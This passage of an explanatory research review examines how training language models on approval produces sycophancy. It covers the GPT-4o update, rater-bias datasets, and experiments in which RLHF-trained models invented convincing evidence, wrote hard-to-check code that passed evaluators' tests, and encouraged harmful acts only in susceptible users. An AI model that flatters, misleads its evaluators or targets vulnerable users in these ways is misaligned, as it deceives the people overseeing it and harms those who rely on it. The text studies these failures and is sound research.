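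Real choices may also not fit any single set of scores. In that case, a positive B guarantees a positive tilt only if B is large compared with the reward model's errors. For instance, if all true and predicted choice probabilities in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of ln 1.5 is large enough when the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find a supportive reply more pleasant even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may prefer replies that match their own beliefs, and some of them share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone who writes that salt speeds up boiling presumably believes it.

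Suppose believers pick the agreeing reply 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. If one independent rater in five is a believer, the agreeing reply wins 40% of comparisons, and training reduces agreement as in the table's last column. If the believer who wrote the prompt does the rating, the agreeing reply wins 80%, and the policy's rate of agreement rises from 30% to 63% at β = 1. This effect of letting people rate replies to their own prompts is a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues have not tested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found different tilts in three datasets with different rating procedures, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who does the rating.

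### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without changing the policy, by drawing N replies, scoring them all and returning the winner. For this best-of-N method, Shapira and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply. That reply beats N − 1 others with probability U^(N−1), and the change in a behaviour's frequency is

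N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

If every agreeing reply about pasta scores above every correction, the top-scoring reply is a correction only when all N replies are corrections. The agreement rate is then 1 − 0.7^N, or 51% for two replies, 76% for four and 97% for ten. Because selection depends only on how the replies rank, a 51% preference among raters would have the same effect as a 60% one. In real reward models, the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect.

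### Tilt in real reward models

To find out how common tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from existing tests of factual knowledge and added a hint of what the user believes. In one version, the user suggests an answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds "but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. The researchers scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

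The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

On most prompts, the reward models favoured correction. Even the 30 to 40% may not measure a preference for agreement alone. The instructions changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may simply favour an encouraging style. The study did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A positive tilt also does not always reward a falsehood, because in one prompt type the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

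They next tested whether tilt predicts the direction of change. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N on a separate language model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts with positive tilt and less common on those with negative tilt. Some link was likely, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the tilt came from replies that one model was instructed to write, and it still predicted the direction of change for another model that had no such instructions.

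The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because it comes from a single pair of models and because corrections had the higher mean score on most prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a bias grew during training, using an AI judge as the evaluator. The theorem takes the reward as given, so it applies to an AI judge as well as to a model of human raters. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained two copies of a small language model, one with a rubric that stressed the value and one with a rubric that stressed its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to stress the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the copies trained to stress the opposites.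 The gap was 1.07 points at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

The pressure in that experiment grew steadily, as expected from the theorem, but its effect was far smaller than in the pasta example. The theorem describes the policy that training would reach with exact optimisation, and the link from raters to tilt assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues list both as limitations. Actual training uses a finite set of comparisons and a network of limited capacity, and either can change the outcome.

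The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a network on one prompt also affects its replies to others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which a more sycophantic model wrote all the preferred replies and a less sycophantic one wrote all the rejected replies. The two sets looked similar and innocuous, but direct preference optimisation on them made the trained model more sycophantic. A rise in sycophancy during training therefore does not prove that raters favoured agreement.

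### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If tilt is the cause, a developer could cancel it by taking points away from agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, the corrected reward is r − λA, where A is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it corrects, and

λ = (1/β) × ln( m₁ / m₀ )

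The penalty is zero whenever this formula gives a negative number. In the pasta example, λ equals ln 1.5 at every β, which is exactly the lead that agreeing replies had. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. It would still endorse the myth 30% of the time, because the method prevents sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce what was already there.

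Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, because computing a separate λ for each prompt would take too much compute. The single penalty keeps average agreement at its starting level, although agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties do.

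Correcting this bias through the reward requires a reliable detector of agreement, such as an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. Agreement is hard to detect because users often only imply their views, and a reply can endorse a view through what it leaves out. Once the detector affects the reward, it becomes part of the evaluator, and training will favour replies that agree in ways the detector misses.

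The formula also requires someone to know which users are mistaken, so the penalty can't cover errors that the developers share. Those errors make premise 2 hardest to escape.

### What the policy needs to know

A general bias towards agreement rewards a policy for agreeing both with users who think salt speeds up boiling and with users who think it makes no difference. To do this, the policy has to detect each user's view, which it can usually read from the prompt. It does not need to represent the rater, because the reward model supplies the exponential weight.

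This requirement is much weaker than the one in the 1,000-question example, where the policy had to identify which questions the rater would get wrong. A policy like Ana, the student who wrote from habit, could go from 30% to 76% agreement without predicting a rater's judgement. Growing sycophancy is thus evidence of fit, and premises 1 to 3 are enough to explain it.

A policy that did model the rater could arrive at the same probabilities. If users rate the replies to their own prompts, tracking the user differs less from tracking the rater, because the user's stance is then direct evidence of the rater's belief.

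*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the agent has a model of what its evaluator prefers, but that the model is wrong. The agent treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of a single scale, so if it believes that flattery wins approval with probability θ, it must believe that honesty does so with probability 1 − θ. It fits θ to its own experience and then chooses whichever reply looks better.

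Suppose the evaluator approves of honest replies 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. An agent with a correct model of the evaluator would be honest. An agent that has always flattered has seen 60% approval, so it sets θ at 0.6, concludes that honesty would get only 40% approval, and keeps flattering. One that has always been honest has seen 80% approval and stays honest. An agent with a mixed history settles on flattery if more than 75% of its past replies were flattering. Xu and colleagues show that honesty is the only stable outcome when it gets approval more than half the time and flattery gets it less than half the time. If both get approval less than half the time, the agent keeps switching between them. Sycophancy can therefore persist even when the evaluator prefers honesty, because the agent misinterprets its record of approval.

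Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families. Each model chose between an honest and a sycophantic reply 50 times in a row, with the last ten results visible in its prompt. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted it, varied widely when both replies usually won approval, and switched most often when both usually failed. The experiment didn't update the models' weights, so it shows how trained models respond to a visible record of rewards, which may differ from what feedback training builds into them. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, since a model with no beliefs about its evaluator would behave the same way if it repeated whatever had recently won approval more than half the time and otherwise switched.

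## Sycophancy as evidence, and how much of it human feedback explains

If training rewards replies that people approve of, and people approve of replies that agree with them, trained assistants should agree with users too readily. They do, and this sycophancy is the most familiar evidence for the argument. It is harder to say how much of it comes from human feedback, because several other parts of training can produce the same behaviour.

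Agreement alone is not evidence of sycophancy. If a user writes that salt raises the boiling point of water, an assistant that agrees is being accurate. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which a user confesses, "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant replies that they did nothing wrong. The reply contradicts the user but may be what they hoped to hear. Measuring sycophancy by counting agreeing replies would wrongly include the first reply and miss the second.

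Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning that a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. To apply that definition, a test has to establish what a good reply would have been, which the first well-known test did not do.

### Early measurements

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), mostly at Anthropic, introduced that test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each prompt contained a short biography that made a user's opinions clear, followed by a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-technology research. The score was the share of answers that matched the user's opinion.

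Larger models matched the user's view more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so on more than 90% of the philosophy and research questions. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none matched the user's view about as often. Feedback training had not removed the sycophancy, but there was no evidence that the training had caused it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user admitted to being unsure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user questioned its answers.

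They then looked for a cause in the human comparisons themselves. From HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, they drew 15,000 pairs of replies. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice by the same rule as a reward model, but with a weighted sum of the features in place of the score difference r(A) − r(B):

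α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if reply A shows the feature more, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is a fitted weight. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, though not always the strongest, and truthful replies were also more likely to win. Optimisation can enlarge such a small advantage. In the idealised calculation for the salted pasta water, a 56% preference for agreement would raise a policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 59% at β = 5.

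Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a persuasive falsehood. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and paired each with a correction and a well-written reply that endorsed the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction, with no explanation, 95% of the time. Part of that preference may have been for detail. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

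These workers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. Their errors are therefore better evidence that unfamiliar claims are hard to judge than that people enjoy agreement. Both problems lower the score of a true answer, but only better-informed raters would fix the difficulty of judging.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies made two kinds of sycophancy less common, though adding a request for truthfulness reduced them further. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed.

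### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of user feedback making a widely used assistant more sycophantic came in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more specific cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal,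 which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

This incident is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models because OpenAI changed its training and soon had a noticeably more sycophantic version of the same assistant. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also came from the people who had written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expected rater bias to be strongest among such people. But OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and reported no test of the ratings data alone. The incident also shows that reward can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, since the main reward signal had been limiting it.

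Approval influenced the decision to release the update as well as its training. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Kumar and Garrabrant had expected selection between versions of a system to be a weaker pressure than training on approval. Here both pushed the same way, and the check that might have caught the problem relied partly on the same kind of judgement that had helped cause it.

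### Whether people prefer sycophantic replies

Users liked the update, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found in experiments on personal advice. In the 2026 version of their study, published in *Science*, they compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or illegality. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

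In one experiment in their preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat. Those who had the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the model that left people less willing to make amends. However, the participants were judging advice about their own conduct, and each interacted with only one model. Their ratings are therefore more like a user's thumbs-up than a contractor's comparison of two replies to a stranger's question.

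Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined comparisons of that second kind, along with votes from ordinary users, in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people ask two models questions and vote for the better answer. Community Alignment, designed to reflect diverse values, contains choices among four replies by annotators in five countries.

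For each exchange in which the user made a claim, a language model judged whether the claim was valid. It also scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check of 299 examples, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

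| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 60% preference in the pasta example, but the user in that example was always wrong. In these datasets, much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right, which is a preference for accuracy.

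The results therefore count against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to provide it, though a narrower version could still hold. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was widest where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the cases in which agreement does the most harm. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Who the raters are and what instructions they receive seems to matter more than any general human preference for agreement.

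Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, rewarding agreement may be justified, but a reward model trained on it could still learn to reward agreement in general. They did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not measure how often this happens.

### Sycophancy before feedback training

Sycophancy could also come from human writing. People often talk with others who share their views, so a model trained to predict conversations may predict agreement as the reply to an opinion. This could explain the high scores that Perez and colleagues found in models without RLHF.

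The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputed that result in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). On one of the same tests, OpenAI's base models, which have only learned to predict text, showed little or no sycophancy, and it did not increase with model size. One of them, davinci, matched the user's view 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no leaning. A rerun with slightly different wording gave 56.7%.

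The two sets of models may have differed in more than who made them. Anthropic's training recipe at the time included a step that taught a model to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If the models with no RLHF had been through that step, they were not pure text predictors. But this can't be the full explanation because, as Yao and colleagues note, another group found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and further training on instructions increased it.

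Part of the disagreement may come from mixing the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues separated, since base models leaned towards suggested answers but seldom gave way to objections. Much of that leaning may come from the models having just read the suggested letter, rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, yet it moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's endorsement did.

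They also show why a falling rate of changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only when the push from a suggestion exceeds its original answer's lead. Post-training made these leads much larger, so many trained models changed their answers less often than their base versions, even though suggestions pushed them at least as hard.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, through their training stages. Each stage was followed by three tests of sycophancy, on factual answers under pressure, matching opinions and flattering personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2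 percentage points in those four.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues report that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%, a much larger rise than the 60.5% to 63.8% that Yang and colleagues measured. Blank and colleagues used a single objection, averaged their results over 11 wordings of it, and chose questions that every model in the study could answer. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions and a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals. Their test overturned most answers even before preference training, which left less room to detect an increase from that training.

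Neither result isolates the effect of human feedback. Blank and colleagues report that Tülu 3's developers built its preference data by having an AI judge rank replies from a pool of models. OLMo 3's developers used an AI judge for about half of their data, and for most of the rest they labelled a large model's replies as better than a small model's. So even if preference training adds little sycophancy to these models, human raters could still add a lot to others.

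Those labels mattered because the large model in OLMo 3's data was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. A model that Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs from those two models abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, of 30 series of open models. In one of their cases, a user describes baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, which was that this was wrong. The user then replied that it was acceptable. The researchers measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after this reply than after a neutral remark.

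Most models yielded before post-training began, though often not because of ordinary web text alone. OLMo 3's yielding jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points above the neutral rate within 2,000 training steps, just as its developers added data that included instructions. Apertus yielded little throughout pretraining and more after supervised fine-tuning. A third model already yielded in the earliest version Huang and Cai could test. Learning to act as an assistant seems to be a large part of the cause in some models, and that learning can start well before anyone compares replies.

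Assistant-style data may also carry the effects of earlier human feedback. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading AI models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of their fine-tuning data. Web text collected since 2023 also contains a lot of chatbot output. If RLHF made the first chatbots sycophantic, a new model could learn the habit by imitating them. Further feedback might then add little, because the model would already agree about as often as the reward favours. Researchers measuring the new model would attribute its sycophancy to pretraining, although it originally came from human feedback on an older model.

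Models from before ChatGPT avoid most of this problem, but their results conflict. PaLM and Anthropic's models were sycophantic, while davinci hardly was. Yang and colleagues scored several datasets by how strongly the text activated a pattern associated with sycophancy inside the models. A collection of Reddit replies written by people scored lower than both the fine-tuning data and the preference-training data. This fits the idea that chatbots' writing contains more sycophancy than people's does, though the evidence is slight and the score is an indirect measure.

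### Warmth training and user profiles

Developers can also produce sycophancy by training for some other quality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) describe one such case in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. In an earlier preprint, they trained five models to give warmer, more empathetic replies. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. This can happen even if no rater prefers a falsehood, because warmth and agreement often go together in human conversation, so training for one can also produce the other. An AI judge can also associate the two, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they rewarded values such as supportiveness.

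Raters might still cause some of this, since a developer may want a warm assistant because users like one. But the false agreement would then be a side effect of a reasonable preference for warmth, and a rater who also cared about accuracy could reward it without noticing.

Information about the user can raise sycophancy without any further training. Many assistants add a profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, to each prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the message's supposed author before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

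A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text was not the cause. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. When that conversation came between the correct profile and the message, the rate was still 2.42 points above the baseline. Long personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points even when they came from a different user, which suggests that a personal tone matters as well as the user's identity. OpenAI similarly observed that memory of a user had in some cases made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

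Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. The group included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the strongest models available by December 2026. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the researchers designed the messages to elicit sycophancy.

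Smaller open models often did worse under direct pressure. The finished models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned 42.6% to 67.9% of their correct factual answers. When a user objected and named a different answer, the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues studied switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

Some of the 14 models almost never agreed inappropriately, even though the developers of all 14 train their assistants on preferences or ratings of some kind. Feedback training can therefore coexist with very little sycophancy, as we would expect from the amplification theorem when the reward favours correction.

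### From agreeing with users to modelling raters

Sycophancy is good evidence of fit to the evaluator when a change in feedback is followed by a change in behaviour. The GPT-4o update is the best example, and the rise in some kinds of sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning is another. A high sycophancy score on a finished model is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the behaviour by imitating people, other chatbots or a warm manner. Human feedback can create, preserve or reduce sycophancy, and the present evidence does not support a single figure for how much of it feedback explains.

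Sycophancy is weaker evidence that a model represents the rater, because a model can agree with users by tracking only their views. In the profile experiment, models answered the same question differently when the information they had about the user changed. They were using information about a person, as the student Carla did when she wrote to suit her examiner, but that person was the user. The experiment did not vary who would score the reply.

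Studies of models' internal activity run into the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it did not. They then added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, this raised sycophancy from 23 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but hardly at all in OLMo 3. So some models encode agreement with the user internally, and their replies can depend on that encoding. Yao and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, which the finished model inherited unchanged. Feedback training may make a model rely more on such an encoding, but it did not create the one in OLMo 3.

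A test of whether a policy uses a model of its rater would need a rater and a user with different beliefs. Suppose a user believes that salt makes water boil faster, and the policy is told that a chemist will score its reply. A policy that generally agrees with users would still endorse the myth, while one that used a model of its rater would correct it.

The pattern of a model's errors could also help show whether it is predicting its raters. A policy that does so should give way mainly on questions its raters get wrong, whereas a habit of agreement would follow their mistakes less closely. Huang and Cai found that post-training largely settles which questions a finished model yields on most. For Tülu 3, the version saved after preference training predicted those questions far better than a model trained from the same base by another route. Post-training therefore affects where a model gives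 way, as well as how often. But Huang and Cai's data include no raters' judgements, so it is unclear whether those are the questions that raters get wrong.

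## Training that wins approval for wrong answers

Training on approval can reward not only sycophantic replies that suit people's beliefs, but also poor work that people would reject if they saw it clearly. In an early case from the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

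The raters misjudged the depth because they were watching a flat image, not because they had mistaken beliefs about grasping. In this example, which is the simplest form of fit, the robot didn't need any information about people. If its hand happened to end up in front of the object and the raters scored that well, training would have made the movement more common.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. This fix was possible because someone had noticed the trick and the missing information was easy to supply. Errors that nobody notices are harder to correct, and approval figures alone may not reveal them.

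### How approval can rise while answers stay the same

Suppose that a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training on approval, and that the training changes only how convincing its answers are.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the rater accepts | 48 of 60 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Wrong answers the rater accepts | 12 of 40 (30%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
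| All answers the rater accepts | 60 of 100 (60%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
| Chance that an accepted answer is correct | 80% | 71% |

A developer who looks only at approval sees a gain of 16 percentage points, although the system is no more accurate. Someone who relies on the accepted answers is now wrong 29% of the time instead of 20%.

The change follows from Bayes' rule. If a is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts and b is the share of wrong ones, then

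odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds that any answer is correct × a / b

The odds that any answer is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by a/b, the rater's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Before training, a/b is 80/30, or about 2.7, so those odds are 4, a probability of 80%. After training, a/b is 90/55, or about 1.6, so the odds are about 2.45, a probability of 71%. The rater's acceptance has become weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Higher approval does not always have this effect, since a/b would rise if training made correct answers clearer and wrong ones no more convincing. Researchers have to know which answers are correct to tell the two cases apart.

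### People who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and there were 34 tests per problem on average.

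The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

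Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The students could write and run their own tests, and everyone was paid more for correct judgments.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
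|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the rise. Carelessness can't explain it either, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

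The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the earlier version sometimes argued for both options. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. In one case, evaluators found the mistake in the earlier program by reading it. They could not follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed all three. On the full set of tests, the trained model's program passed 32.6%, compared with 58.1% for the earlier program.

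The evaluators wrote their tests after training had ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict the tests people write. But a reward for passing the two easiest tests favours any program that handles easy inputs, and people tend to test easy inputs. A habit of writing such programs, like the student Ana's habit of opening every essay with a definition, would therefore be enough to pass the evaluators' tests without predicting them.

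When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness rose and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. The training method was otherwise the same, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem. But the reading model trained on correctness gave unconvincing explanations, and its evaluators often said they were unsure, so training only for correctness may do little to help people recognize correct answers.

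### A dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage during training. The policy saw only the start of the passage, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. When they reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so sounding convincing was the main way to score higher.

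They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The passage therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline.

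Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short, and that a limit on output length might have favoured dense code, but they did not retrain the model for that task. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because raters with little time can't check long sources either.

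The criticism makes the reading results a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It doesn't change the finding that people who had the passage in front of them accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment shows what training can do when neither the policy nor the evaluator has access to the truth. A longer input would have supplied the truth here, but nobody could supply it that way for a question that no expert can answer. The programming results are less affected by the criticism and are better evidence that ordinary, incomplete checking can be exploited.

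### Better-informed and assisted raters

The repaired reading experiment also supports the common reply that developers should give evaluators better information. Once the reward model could see the passage, training made the policy more accurate. The white lines in the robot video worked for a similar reason. Both repairs depended on the relevant facts being available and easy to use. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had the full program and could run it, but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

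An AI assistant could check more than a person has time to check, but raters need to know when to trust it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which raters checked factual claims with an assistant that was less accurate than they were on those claims. The assistant's mistakes could mislead them, but its search results and verified quotations might still contain evidence they would have missed.

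*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's outputs to test how well experts who rated teaching videos would catch them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong and 17% where it was right, so the judge had limited influence in either direction.

Those errors did not come from training that rewarded getting past the experts. If developers trained an assistant on raters' approval too, it could become more convincing when wrong, like the system it was meant to check.

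### Harmful replies aimed at susceptible users

A single habit can mislead raters who share a weakness, but when people differ, a policy can gain more by treating them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave replies a thumbs up or down. Micah Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, who accept in their critique that user feedback can create such incentives.

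In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement. Each prompt described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on the users' feedback.

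Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. Given two prompts that differed only in the user's character, it gave encouragement in one case and sound advice in the other. The effect also appeared when users were not described as gullible but other clues showed who was susceptible.

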